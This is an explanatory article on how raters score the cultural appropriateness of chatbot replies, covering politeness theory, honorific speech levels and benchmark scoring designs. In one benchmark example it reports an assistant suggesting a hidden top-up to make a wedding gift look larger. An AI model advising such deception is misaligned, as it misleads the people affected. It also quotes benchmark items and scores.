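# How people judge the cultural appropriateness of chatbot replies: politeness levels, idioms and humour

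## What cultural appropriateness means in a chat reply

The cultural appropriateness of a chatbot's reply is how well it fits what members of a community expect in that situation and relationship. Researchers usually measure it by asking native speakers to score replies. They distinguish it from fluency, which is how grammatical and natural the language is, whatever the situation. Large language models, which generate the text of modern chatbots, write fluently in many languages, but a fluent reply can still be tone-deaf, meaning wrong for the relationship, the occasion or the custom.

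Suppose a man in his sixties has just uploaded his identity papers to a Japanese bank for the third time. He politely asks the bank's chat assistant whether they have arrived and when he can expect his new card. The reply opens with *go-kurō-sama deshita*, roughly "thank you for your trouble", then confirms that the papers have arrived and that the card goes out on Thursday. It is in correct Japanese, uses polite verb endings and answers both questions. But by convention, a superior says *go-kurō-sama* to a subordinate who has finished a job, so a native speaker would hear the bank talking down to its customer.

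### Four things a reply can get wrong

The bank's reply insults the customer even though it is grammatical, natural, accurate and helpful. Small changes would make it fail in these other ways. A wrong particle after "card" would make it ungrammatical and unnatural. If the card actually goes out on Monday, the reply is inaccurate. If it confirmed the papers but left out the card, it would still be true and well written, but less helpful.

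Factual content and appropriateness are the pair people most often confuse, because both can be called "cultural knowledge". In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) complain that most cultural tests of language models are trivia quizzes about customs and traditions. A model could correctly answer a quiz question about *go-kurō-sama*, a Japanese expression of thanks normally used to subordinates, and still say it to a customer. One of the paper's examples holds the content fixed. A friend asks what changed after a failed exam, and every version of the answer reports a better study routine. The proud version calls the routine superior and treats all future exams as good as passed, while the humble one describes the failure as a reminder to work harder. Which version is right depends on the situation, the speakers' relationship and their cultural background.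 Similarly, in some communities a guest should refuse an offer of food at first and then accept it. Persian *taarof*, a ritual courtesy of offers and refusals, is a well-known example. A host who understands the guest's first "no" but takes it literally has missed the custom.

Havaldar and colleagues also deny that a conversation has one correct style. They lay five possible answers along a scale, from proud to humble for instance, ask people from a given country to pick the most fitting, and treat as acceptable whatever falls within 0.674 standard deviations of the average pick. If the picks follow a bell curve, that band holds the middle half of them. So appropriateness has soft edges, where a Japanese particle is mostly just right or wrong. (Their conversations are all in English, which leaves the grammatical side of politeness out of view.)

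The four-way split is a practical tool, but its categories overlap in places. Register, the variety of a language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or intimate, belongs partly to fluency and partly to appropriateness. An email to a landlord written like a text to a close friend may contain no errors, but one reader might reasonably call it unnatural and another might reasonably call it rude.

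### Wrong form, wrong relationship

Long before chatbots, linguists who study language learners called mistakes like the bank's "pragmatic failure", meaning that the sentence is correct but its social meaning does not suit the situation. In her 1983 article *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure*, the British linguist Jenny Thomas classified these failures by cause.

Pragmalinguistic failure occurs when a speaker knows what they want to communicate but picks an expression that communicates something else in that language. Thomas gives the example of a Russian learner of English who says "of course" for "yes", because the Russian *konechno* can be a friendly yes. When asked whether a restaurant is good, the learner answers "of course", and the English speaker takes this to imply that the question was stupid.

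Sociopragmatic failure starts earlier, when a speaker misjudges the relationship or how much they are asking. Thomas gave the example of cigarettes, which were so nearly free in the Soviet Union that a Russian could ask a stranger for one with little ceremony. In Britain, the same direct request presumed too much. A learner who makes this mistake may know the polite formulas in English but see no need to use them.

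The bank's reply could be either kind. The model may treat the man as a valued customer everywhere else and get only the thank-you formula wrong, or it may treat him throughout the conversation as a junior who has done as he was told. The customer is equally irritated either way, and a developer can't tell from one sentence which it was. The repairs differ a good deal, because the first problem calls for a better phrase and the second for a better estimate of who is talking to whom.

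Thomas also thought that listeners judge rudeness more harshly when the speaker is fluent. They forgive a learner's grammar mistakes because the mistakes show that the speaker is still learning, but when the grammar is good, they attribute rudeness to the speaker's character. Ellen Rintell and Candace Mitchell wrote in 1989 that no grammar error can make a speaker seem "so incompetent, so inappropriate, so foreign" as breaking a language's rules of use (quoted in Pohl, 2004). A chatbot with flawless grammar resembles a very advanced learner, so it is reasonable to expect readers to be just as unforgiving when it seems rude.

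### How much politeness is due

Thomas's distinction classifies mistakes but doesn't determine how polite a given reply should be. The standard starting point for that is the theory in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They studied three unrelated languages closely (Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English) and proposed a model of politeness for all societies.

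The central notion is face, the public self-image that every member of a community wants to keep. Negative face is the want to act freely and without imposition, and positive face is the want to be liked and approved of. Much of ordinary talk threatens one or the other. A request intrudes on the hearer's freedom, a criticism threatens their wish for approval, and even an offer puts them under some obligation. Polite language softens the threat. Positive politeness shows appreciation and common ground, while negative politeness uses hedges, apologies and indirectness, and leaves the hearer a way out.

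How much softening an act needs depends on its weight, which Brown and Levinson give as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in that culture. In this theory, speakers estimate all three, and the estimates add up to the act's weight. Borrowing a pen from the colleague at the next desk is low on all three, so "Got a pen?" is enough. Asking a department head you met last week to read forty pages by Monday is high on all three. As the weight rises, speakers move from speaking bluntly to showing appreciation, then to hedging and apologising, then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing.

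The sum fits Thomas's two types of failure well. Misjudging D, P or R is a sociopragmatic failure (the cigarettes example is a mistake about R). Judging the total correctly but choosing words that don't convey that much politeness is a pragmalinguistic failure. The sum also explains how a rater can hear that a reply is too casual without being able to say why, since a total that is too low looks the same whichever term caused it.

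The kind of politeness matters as well as the amount. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) contrasts two ways a chatbot might comment on somebody's work. "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" is negative politeness, which uses hedges and keeps its distance. A reply that begins "I love your creativity here" and then wonders about building on it is positive politeness. Where people expect rapport, the hedged sentence can seem cold or insincere even if its advice is sound, and adding more hedges would make it worse.

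### The objection from Japanese

In the late 1980s two Japanese linguists, Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto, challenged the formula's assumption that politeness exists to soften threats. Matsumoto's best-known example is the remark that today is Saturday, which asks nothing of anybody and criticises nobody. A Japanese speaker still has to choose between *kyō wa doyōbi da*, *kyō wa doyōbi desu* and *kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu*, which give the same information but range from plain to very formal. The choice depends on who is listening.

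Matsumoto took this to show that Japanese politeness is mainly about acknowledging one's position relative to others. She even called the wish to protect individual territory "alien" to Japanese. Ide named the principle *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". The speaker recognises the ranks and roles in play and uses the forms that go with them. These forms include honorifics (words or endings that show respect to the listener or to the person spoken about), terms of address, set formulas, and speech levels, the degrees of politeness that Japanese, Korean and Javanese mark in grammar or vocabulary. Ide contrasted discernment with "volition", the optional strategies that interested Brown and Levinson, such as joking, seeking agreement or wording a request pessimistically. Speakers have much less choice about discernment, and those who ignore it offend others and damage their own standing.

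According to Haugh (2005), the vast majority of critics who worked on languages other than Japanese also held that negative face, with its stress on personal autonomy, is biased towards an Anglo-American idea of politeness.

In 1997 Usami, and separately Fukada and Asato, defended the formula as it stood. They argued that a superior listener raises P, so even a remark about Saturday gains weight and needs a more polite ending. This is a poor answer, as Pizziconi says in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, even though she sides with much of the original theory. If the remark threatens nobody, a bigger P doesn't explain what the ending is supposed to soften.

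Pizziconi's own reply concerns the other main piece of evidence, the greeting *dōzo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say on being introduced and which literally means something like "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto took it for a request, and so an imposition, yet it is plainly deferential. If people can show deference by imposing, then deference in Japanese can't consist in keeping impositions small. Pizziconi argues from the grammar that the greeting isn't an imposition at all. Its humble verb construction normally requires that the act benefit the hearer. A student can use it to offer to write down the class's email addresses for the teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write the teacher an essay. In apparent exceptions, such as the standard apology for keeping someone waiting, the speaker is thanking the hearer for putting up with the trouble. The adverb *dōzo* also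 supports her reading. "Open the window" is a request when preceded by *sumimasen ga* ("excuse me, but"), and an invitation to go ahead when preceded by *dōzo*. On this reading, the greeting compliments the hearer by treating them as someone with favours to give, and so is a case of positive politeness.

She also collects signs that Japanese speakers do respect one another's territory. For example, a speaker can tell a friend flatly that he is overexcited, or ask whether he might be. The question contains no honorific, but it is softer because the speaker claims less certainty.

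This reply counts against the strong claim that territory is alien to Japanese and badly weakens the argument from the greeting, but it has much less force against the Saturday example. Pizziconi grants that Ide and Matsumoto had found politeness markers the theory lacked, which speakers use whether or not anything needs softening. She mainly doubts that obeying a norm can be clearly separated from choosing a strategy, since speakers who want to make a good impression often do so by following the norm carefully. Matsumoto can also respond that devices that look alike in two languages may rest on different principles, which a list of Japanese hedges can't rule out.

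Judging chat replies doesn't require settling which principle is more fundamental. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi treats politeness both as a strategic device and as "social indexing", the marking of relative social position, and notes that the field has no uniform definition of it. A Japanese reply has to be appropriate in both senses. An English sentence about the weather can leave the relationship between speaker and listener more or less unspecified, but the last syllables of its Japanese counterpart mark that relationship, so a chatbot has no neutral form to use. The bank's reply got its endings right but failed on a set formula, which is also on Ide's list. Another reply might use every form correctly and still hedge where the user hoped for some warmth.

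### Scores and raters

Researchers measure these reactions in two main ways. A holistic score is a single rating of the whole reply, given without adding up separate criteria. An analytic score is a separate rating for each named criterion, such as grammar, politeness or helpfulness. Both commonly use a Likert scale, a numbered scale that here usually runs from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). An analytic rater might give the bank's reply 5 for grammar, accuracy and helpfulness but 1 for appropriateness. A holistic rater has to decide how much the insult should lower the overall score.

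A native-speaker rater grew up with the language and scores a reply by their own sense of what people in their community would say. This category is less precise than it sounds. Havaldar and colleagues use nationality and language as proxies for culture, and acknowledge that neither matches it perfectly. As Pizziconi points out, the Japanese in the dispute over Saturday is the Tokyo-based standard. A native speaker from another region, or one forty years younger than the bank's customer, may not think the reply sounds like a foreman at all.

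## How raters turn a reply into a single score

Researchers score appropriateness by writing a situation, having a model reply in it, and asking native speakers to rate the reply. Language testers assess human learners in much the same way. In *Rater variation in the assessment of speech acts*, four native speakers of English rated the requests and opinions of 48 Japanese students for appropriateness on a five-point scale, then explained some of their ratings in interviews.

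In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to seven language models in Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese. Most of their test consists of factual questions, summaries and translations, but it also includes 15 conversations in each language where a good reply requires some feeling for local manners, idiom or humour.

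### From a scenario to an average

The work starts with a scenario, because nobody can judge whether a reply is appropriate without knowing who is talking to whom. Each scenario in this study is a conversation of two to four turns. In one, a Cantonese user makes a pun that the model has to understand. Native speakers wrote all the users' lines, with slang, honorifics and switches between languages where these came naturally. Lines translated from English would tend to keep English manners. In a Japanese scenario from the paper, the user wants to phone their grandmother in the countryside to apologise for not visiting lately, and asks the assistant how to say so without being rude.

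The model receives the earlier turns of the conversation as a finished script, including any lines attributed to the assistant, and writes only the next one. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, calls this static evaluation because the model's reply has no influence on what the user says afterwards. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, points out that if a model's first answer strays even slightly from the script, the user's next pre-written line can stop making sense. Fixing the earlier turns avoids this problem and puts every model in the same situation.

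Scripted assistant turns can also make the task easier for the model. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared conversations in which models produced their own earlier turns with conversations in which GPT-5.5 had written them. The GPT-5.5 turns helped when a model had to keep track of a condition that was easy to overlook, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the assistant's turns and kept the user's. Good earlier replies probably helped by restating the condition. Politeness could well work the same way. If the scripted assistant has already addressed the user at the right speech level, the model only has to continue in the same style, and the test won't reveal whether it would have started too casually. A static test also can't show whether a model can detect that it has offended someone and recover.

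When generating the replies, Xia and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so each model always chose the most probable next word. This makes the results easier to repeat, but raters see only one reply per scenario, not the range of replies that different users might get.

The text the model reads beforehand probably matters more. In the grandmother scenario, a system message (a standing instruction for the conversation) describes the assistant as a teacher of polite Japanese and asks for natural, warm honorific language. With that instruction, the model doesn't have to work out that politeness is due. In Thomas's terms, the message settles much of the sociopragmatic question and leaves mainly the pragmalinguistic one. A good score here is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would treat a user who gave no such hint.

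The raters were three native speakers for each language, all with a background in linguistics or translation. They worked from detailed guidelines after practising on a few examples. They read the whole conversation and then the reply, because the same words, like the bank's *go-kurō-sama deshita*, can be right or wrong depending on who is speaking. They did not see which model had written the reply, since a famous name might lead them to rate it more favourably. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this kind of attribution bias in judgements of literary style, by people and by AI evaluators. Even with the name hidden, a rater who uses ChatGPT daily may recognise its style.

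The paper is inconsistent about what raters are asked to score. Xia and colleagues list three ratings for each dialogue reply when they describe the task: cultural appropriateness, helpfulness and correctness, and fluency. But when they describe the rating procedure, they say raters give "a holistic score for appropriateness and helpfulness", with optional written comments. The results section reports a figure for "cultural appropriateness", so a 4.5 may measure manners alone, or manners and usefulness together. For example, a warm and courteous reply to the grandchild that offers no wording for the phone call would deserve a high score if raters judged only manners, but a middling one if they also judged usefulness.

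Raters could mark a reply as incomprehensible or critically wrong, which counted as a 1, and they discussed large disagreements. Finally, the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports the objection that most statistical measures don't suit ordinal data, in which numbers give an order but no distances. Even if the steps are equal, an average of 4.5 could come from equal numbers of 4s and 5s, or from seven 5s and a single 1. The average therefore doesn't show whether a bank using these replies would insult one customer in eight.

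### What the seven models scored

Xia and colleagues report the dialogue scores for groups of models, pooled across the three languages. The table below shows these scores next to the fluency scores from the rest of the test, which are averaged here across the models in each group and across the languages.

| Models | Appropriateness in dialogue | Fluency in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4.5 | 4.58 |
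| LLaMA 3.1 (70B), Mistral Large 2 | about 3.8 | 4.05 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 13B, Mistral 7B | 2 to 2.5 | 3.00 |

The top group is made up of commercial systems, and the other two are mid-sized and small open models, which anyone can download. According to the paper, the mid-sized models occasionally missed cultural cues, while the small ones often misunderstood slang or gave generic answers. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how a current chatbot would do. The two-point gap between the best and the worst is large enough to take seriously, even with only 15 scenarios per language. Smaller differences can't be seen in these figures, because a single figure covers three models and three languages. For example, every model's fluency was lowest in Cantonese, and if its politeness was also worst there, the pooled average would not show it.

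The table's fluency and appropriateness scores describe different texts, so they can't establish that appropriateness lags behind fluency, or that it lags further in weaker models. The fluency scores come from answers to factual questions, summaries and translations, and the paper gives no fluency scores for the dialogues. To show that fluency and appropriateness differ, a study needs to score the same replies for both. The dialogue scores may be lower because conversation is harder to write than a summary, which would make the replies less fluent as well, or because the score included helpfulness and some answers were unhelpful. The two sets of scores also fall together from group to group, as one would expect if both depended on a single general ability.

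The study therefore supports the modest claim that the weaker models of that period wrote less appropriate replies. It justifies the holistic score on the grounds that a reply "might be fluent but culturally tone-deaf". That is true, but the study's averages can't show how often it happens.

### The apology to the grandmother

The paper prints a sample reply to the grandmother scenario. In it, the assistant suggests that the user say on the phone *obāchan, saikin nakanaka ai ni ikenakute gomen ne* ("Grandma, I'm sorry I haven't been able to visit lately"), then ask *genki ni shiteru?* ("how have you been?") and promise to come soon. This is the plain, affectionate Japanese a grandchild uses with a grandmother they are close to. The user's draft already contained the apology, *gomen ne*. The only polite verb ending (*narimasu*) is in the surrounding sentence, where the assistant tells the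 user that this wording will sound polite and kind.

The sample reply is good advice for a grandchild, because many Japanese families would find a formal apology oddly distant. But the system message asked for honorific language, and Xia and colleagues comment that the model needs to use "respectful language to refer to the grandmother". One defence of the reply is that the assistant should use polite endings with the user, and it does use one, while the grandchild should be warm with the grandmother. However, the results appear to be based on a different standard. GPT-4 is praised for "fully respectful phrasing" in this scenario, and the raters marked LLaMA 3.1's informal tone as impolite, although the sample reply is also informal.

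LLaMA 3.1 may have been casual towards the user or used forms rougher than *gomen ne*, but a reader can't tell because the results section quotes neither model's reply. It explains the Japanese mistake with a Turkish analogy, in which the model used *sen*, the familiar word for "you", where it should have used the polite *siz*. The Japanese wouldn't normally involve a choice between pronouns, since a grandchild would say *obāchan* instead of "you" and show politeness mainly through the verbs. The analogy conveys that the tone was too familiar but doesn't identify which Japanese words were wrong.

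This weakens any conclusion about what Japanese speakers want. It doesn't overturn the averages, which rest on 45 scenarios, and a few odd judgements probably wouldn't change the ordering of the models. If raters took the system message as their standard, they were partly scoring obedience to an instruction, and a stiff reply could score higher than a loving one. If they went by what a grandmother would like to hear, the informal reply should have scored well. Xia and colleagues also write that GPT-4 and GPT-4o erred mainly towards over-formality and wordiness, but over-formality might not count as a fault in a scenario that rewards "fully respectful" language.

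### A column for each quality

One remedy for a muddled score is to ask about each quality separately. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations in ten countries of East and Southeast Asia. GPT-5 mini, working without a fixed script, plays a user from one of 58 communities and reveals the relevant facts over several turns, so the model being tested has to ask for them or infer them. Each conversation gets six scores from 1 to 5, three for the assistance (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and three for how realistic the conversation is (naturalness, plausibility and typicality). A language model assigned the scores in the main comparison of 18 models. A panel of 42 people scored 1,250 conversations on the same six qualities and had to write a comment when they gave a low score.

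Raters score tone-deafness under harmlessness, as one of the six columns; none is called appropriateness. A mildly tone-deaf reply gets a 3, a clear misstep likely to cause offence gets a 2, and a direct breach of a listed taboo gets a 1, the same score as dangerous advice.

The same conversation can score high for naturalness and low for cultural fit. In one of the low-scoring conversations, a Christian woman from Malaysian Borneo has had dinner at a neighbour's house, where the neighbours brought *tuak*, a local alcoholic drink. She has little time or money to return the favour, and asks whether to bring a small jar of *tuak* or host a simple lunch. The assistant recommends the jar and helps her write a friendly note. The conversation scored 4 for naturalness but received the lowest possible score, 1, for harmlessness, because the assistant never checked whether the neighbours drink alcohol,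 in a village where some may be Muslim.

The score of 1 is open to dispute, however. The neighbours had served *tuak* themselves, the user had suggested it, and she mentioned "mixed neighbours" only in her third message. The model that scored the conversation had a hidden list of taboos, including one on serving alcohol to Muslim guests. A local person without the list might have been more forgiving, at least of the first reply.

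Averaging separate scores also loses information. The *tuak* conversation got 2 for helpfulness, 5 for honesty and 1 for harmlessness, an average of 2.67. In another conversation, an Indonesian man asks about a cash gift for his nephew's church wedding. The assistant gives sensible local amounts, then suggests a hidden top-up to make the public total look larger. That conversation got 3, 4 and 1, which also averages 2.67. Neither the average nor the harmlessness score shows that the first problem was a careless gift and the second a small deception.

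The ranking of the models can also change with how scores are combined. GPT-5 mini had the highest average for assistance, at 4.28 compared with 4.11 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 broke no listed taboo or safety rule in 91.0% of its conversations, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5 mini. Someone who cares most about avoiding offence would therefore choose GPT-5.4.

Across all 18 models, naturalness scores ranged only from 3.83 to 4.07, while harmlessness scores ranged from 3.45 to 4.47. That fits the idea that models now differ much more in judgement than in how naturally they converse. However, naturalness scores varied little partly because they also cover the simulated user's lines, which the same model wrote every time.

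In *SEADIALOGUES*, Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues (2025) had people score fluency and cultural relevance separately. Models wrote both sides of a chat between two people, and three native annotators per language rated the dialogues from 1 to 3 for fluency and from 0 to 3 for cultural relevance. Llama-3.1's Indonesian dialogues averaged 2.83 for fluency but only 1.95 for cultural relevance. Javanese dialogues by Aya, an open multilingual model, averaged 1.09 for fluency, barely above the minimum, but 1.93 for cultural relevance. The scales differ, so the size of each gap means little. It is safer to compare models on one scale at a time. In Javanese, GPT-4o mini beat Aya by 1.64 points on fluency but by only 0.30 on cultural relevance.

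This is better evidence of separation than the Xia study offers, but "cultural relevance" differs from appropriateness. The guidelines tell annotators to look for cultural references and check that they are correct. A dialogue with no cultural aspect gets 0, while one full of inaccuracies or stereotypes gets 1. A polite conversation about the weather could therefore score lower than one that describes a festival incorrectly. Al Kautsar and colleagues instructed the models to set every conversation in a polite setting and have the speakers address each other with honorifics, but annotators had no separate rating for whether the honorifics were right. An annotator who thought an honorific was wrong could deduct points for naturalness, for cultural relevance, or not at all.

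### Why separate scores run together

Scoring each quality in its own column only helps if raters can judge the qualities separately, and there is evidence that they often can't. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by mixing ordinary answers with answers that the same model had written to a different question. The switched answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the switch had no bearing on whether their statements were true. Their obvious irrelevance still led raters to mark them down for factual errors.

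*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in the grading of learners' writing. Raters' overall grades predicted the reference scores for individual qualities better than their separate scores for those qualities did. For the quality labelled "willingness", the rank correlation with the reference score was 0.75 for the overall grade and 0.70 for the separate score. The paper suggests a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score, as well as real connections between the qualities.

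The halo effect could work in either direction for politeness. A rater who feels insulted by the bank's reply may give it 3 for helpfulness, even though it answered both questions. A rater may also give a blunt reply a higher score for tact because its grammar is excellent. One known remedy is to collect each score in a separate task, so that raters judging helpfulness don't have to think about politeness. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that this makes the scores less correlated but costs more, because researchers have to run several tasks instead of one.

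### Asking for a choice instead of a grade

Havaldar and colleagues avoid the grading problem by having raters pick the most fitting of five replies. Their benchmark has 48 short conversations, one for each combination of six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, and eight relationships, such as boss and employee, neighbours, or grandparent and grandchild. Three people from each of eight countries chose the replies that best fit the culture they grew up in.

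With this design, raters don't need to agree on what a 4 means, and helpfulness can't affect the result because the content stays the same. The design also shows whether expectations depend on the relationship. The Indian raters expected more gratitude at work than within the family, where people treat help more as a duty. The Nigerian raters favoured insistent offers of food and gifts in every relationship. An average over all scenarios, like the one in the Xia study, would reduce both patterns to a single national level of politeness.

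The benchmark gives a model the country, the situation and the five replies, and the model picks one, so it may recognise the right tone without being able to produce it. Five models chose an acceptable reply 64% of the time for the United States and for the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random guess would succeed. Havaldar and colleagues round the accepted range to whole replies, and in their illustration, a range from 1.25 to 2.67 makes three of the five replies correct. A random guess would succeed 60% of the time in that case, but only 20% of the time where the three raters agreed exactly. The ranking of countries therefore depends partly on how much each country's raters disagreed, since disagreement widens the accepted range.

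### What one number catches, and what it hides

Even with these alternatives, there is a good argument for asking for a single score, because appropriateness belongs to the reply as a whole. Each sentence of a condolence message can be correct, kind and suitably formal, and the message can still be unbearable because it ends with a cheerful offer of further assistance. A rater can notice that at once, but a list of criteria is unlikely to include it. The same is true of faults that nobody foresaw, like the honorifics in the Southeast Asian dialogues. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing together with language models, makes the general point that an overall judgement resembles a reader's impression, in which all the factors work together.

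A holistic rater can also let one fault outweigh everything else. If a reply that talks down to a customer gets three 5s and a 1 on the bank's four analytic scores, its average is still a respectable 4, but a holistic rater can give it a 1. Brown and Levinson would expect something like this, since an accurate delivery date doesn't make a threat to face less serious.

Letting raters decide how much each fault matters is also the main weakness, because they don't record the weights they use. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* estimated these weights by comparing overall scores with separate marks for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, and four of the ten types did not contribute to it. Nobody had told the raters to rank the errors this way. If raters of chat replies care about usefulness as much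 as those raters cared about refusals, a helpful but rude reply could get a 4, and the rudeness would have almost no effect on the average.

A developer also can't tell from a single score what to fix. In the Xia study, GPT-4 tended to be too formal, and Claude 3.5 was occasionally blunt in sensitive Turkish conversations. Both models belong to the group that averaged about 4.5, so only the researchers' notes on errors show that they need different fixes.

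An easy way to solve part of the problem is to spell out what the score includes. In *Comparing holistic and analytic marking methods in assessing speech act production* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023), native speakers of Chinese rated learners' spoken requests and refusals. The holistic scale lists five components: communicative function, prosody, fluency, appropriateness and grammaticality. The analytic scale gives each component its own score, and the same raters marked the same recordings both ways. A chatbot study with this design could identify the replies whose overall and separate scores conflict, which are the ones most worth reading.

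Raters should probably answer the overall question first, before they learn from a list of criteria what to look for, and give the separate scores in later passes to limit the halo effect. This takes more of the raters' time. Seven models and 45 scenarios produce 315 replies, so three raters answering one overall question about each reply would give 945 ratings. Separate passes for appropriateness, helpfulness and fluency would bring the total to 3,780.

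## Politeness levels built into grammar

When Korean or Japanese readers find a chatbot rude, the cause is often a verb ending. This makes speech levels the easiest part of cultural appropriateness to identify, and a simple program can check some of it. Models still make mistakes because a correctly formed ending must also suit the person addressed throughout the conversation.

### The same sentence at each level

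Korean has six levels for addressing a listener, two of which are fading, according to Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*. Three of the others matter most for a chatbot. Each takes its name from a form of the verb *hada*, "do". This is how a Korean speaker asks "Who is in charge?" at each of them:

| Level | Sentence | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
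| *Hapsyo* (formal polite) | *Nuga damdanghamnikka?* | First meetings, announcements, formal service |
| *Haeyo* (informal polite) | *Nuga damdanghaeyo?* | Most everyday talk outside one's close circle |
| *Hae* (intimate) | *Nuga damdanghae?* | Close friends and family |

Only the ending changes. *Hapsyo* and *haeyo* are both polite but differ in formality. A separate marker shows respect for the person the sentence is about, so a Korean can say *halmeoni osyeo* ("Grandmother is coming") to a friend, speaking casually to the friend and respectfully of the grandmother.

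Japanese honorific language, *keigo*, makes a similar division. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, lists its respectful, humble and polite forms, and notes that the choice depends both on who is listening and on whom the verb refers to. To say that somebody is coming tomorrow, a speaker can use the plain *ashita kuru* or the polite *ashita kimasu*. The respectful *ashita irasshaimasu* raises the person who is coming, while the humble *ashita mairimasu* lowers them. None of the four sentences has a subject, but a listener takes *irasshaimasu* to be about a customer or a superior, and *mairimasu* to be about the speaker or somebody on the speaker's side. That can include the speaker's own boss, whom an employee raises inside the office but lowers when talking to a client. A model that chooses forms by rank alone will therefore get some of them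 wrong.

Javanese changes much of the vocabulary as well. In the following example from *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025), a woman called Srini eats *pecel*, vegetables in peanut sauce, off a folded banana leaf.

| Level | Sentence |
|---|---|
| *Ngoko* (informal) | *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk.* |
| *Ngoko alus* (refined informal) | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk.* |
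| *Krama* (formal) | *Mbak Srini nedha pecel ajangipun pincuk.* |
| *Krama alus* (refined formal) | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk.* |

The ending *-e* becomes *-ipun* in both *krama* versions, which suit a listener of higher status or one the speaker doesn't know. Both *alus* versions use the verb *dhahar*, "eat", to honour Srini. In one of the study's scenarios, two friends of equal standing discuss what one friend's father ate today. Both are expected to use *ngoko alus*, the second level, because it is informal between the friends but respectful towards the father.

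Other languages put the choice mainly into the word for "you" and its verb. German has two forms of "Where do you live?", *Wo wohnst du?* for friends and *Wo wohnen Sie?* for strangers. Turkish usually drops the pronoun, but the verb still shows the difference (*Nerede oturuyorsun?* or *Nerede oturuyorsunuz?*). Hindi has three forms, with *tū* for intimates or inferiors, *tum* for familiar equals and *āp* for respect. When the question is put to a man, it is *tū kahā̃ rahtā hai?*, *tum kahā̃ rahte ho?* or *āp kahā̃ rahte haĩ?* Bengali has a similar series in *tui*, *tumi* and *āpni*. Both languages also grade respect for people being talked about. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" has to be either the respectful *ve chikitsak hain* or the plain *vaha chikitsak hai*.

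### Three faults, and too much politeness

A low score for politeness can hide three different faults, which need different repairs.

The first is a malformed honorific. Farhansyah and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn an informal Javanese sentence, "Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?", into *krama alus*. The model used polite words for "your" and "what" but left "hair", "smell" and "use" informal. Japanese has a well-known opposite error, *ossharareru*, which adds a respectful ending to a verb for "say" that is already respectful. Readers may forgive either as a learner's mistake, as Thomas thought listeners forgave bad grammar.

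The second fault is using a correctly formed politeness level that doesn't suit the relationship. If a Korean bank answers a customer in *hae*, a grammar checker will find nothing wrong. Some Japanese errors fall between the two faults. An assistant that asks a customer *ashita mairimasu ka?* ("Are you coming tomorrow?") has formed the humble verb correctly but applied it to the wrong person.

The third is a politeness level that shifts between turns. An assistant might greet a customer in *hapsyo*, give its second answer in *haeyo* and its third in *hae*. Raters can't detect this from a single reply, and even when they see the whole conversation they have to decide which changes matter, since Koreans often mix *hapsyo* and *haeyo* in one polite conversation, and friends may agree to drop the polite endings for good. Here only the change to *hae* is offensive, because the customer never invited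 it.

A chatbot that always uses the highest speech level can sound cold or sarcastic. Speech levels also mark distance (the D in Brown and Levinson's formula), so a very formal apology to one's grandmother would sound cold. Japanese has an expression, *ingin burei*, for courtesy so elaborate that it amounts to insolence, and a German who suddenly calls an old friend *Sie* is probably joking or furious. How soon formality becomes odd varies even between neighbouring languages. Aji and Cohn (2025), in *LORAXBENCH*, write that formal Javanese can feel awkward in everyday settings, whereas speakers of Sundanese and Madurese use their formal registers more often. For a bank's chatbot, too much formality is still usually a safer mistake than too little, but it is a more serious problem for a companion chatbot.

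### LoCar: keeping to an assigned level

The most detailed test of Korean politeness levels comes from the car industry. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and the carmaker BMW wanted to know which language model would make a good in-car assistant. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models, about half of them Korean, on 13 qualities, including conciseness, asking for clarification and remembering what the driver had said. The levels *hae*, *haeyo* and *hapsyo* each counted as a separate quality.

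The questions were about navigation and the owner's manual. For each test item, the researchers picked one of the three levels at random and told the model to answer in it. They counted the reply as correct only if every sentence used that level. The table shows the share of correct replies for six of the models.

| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
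| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Solar Pro 3 (Korean) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Kanana 1.5 (Korean) | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

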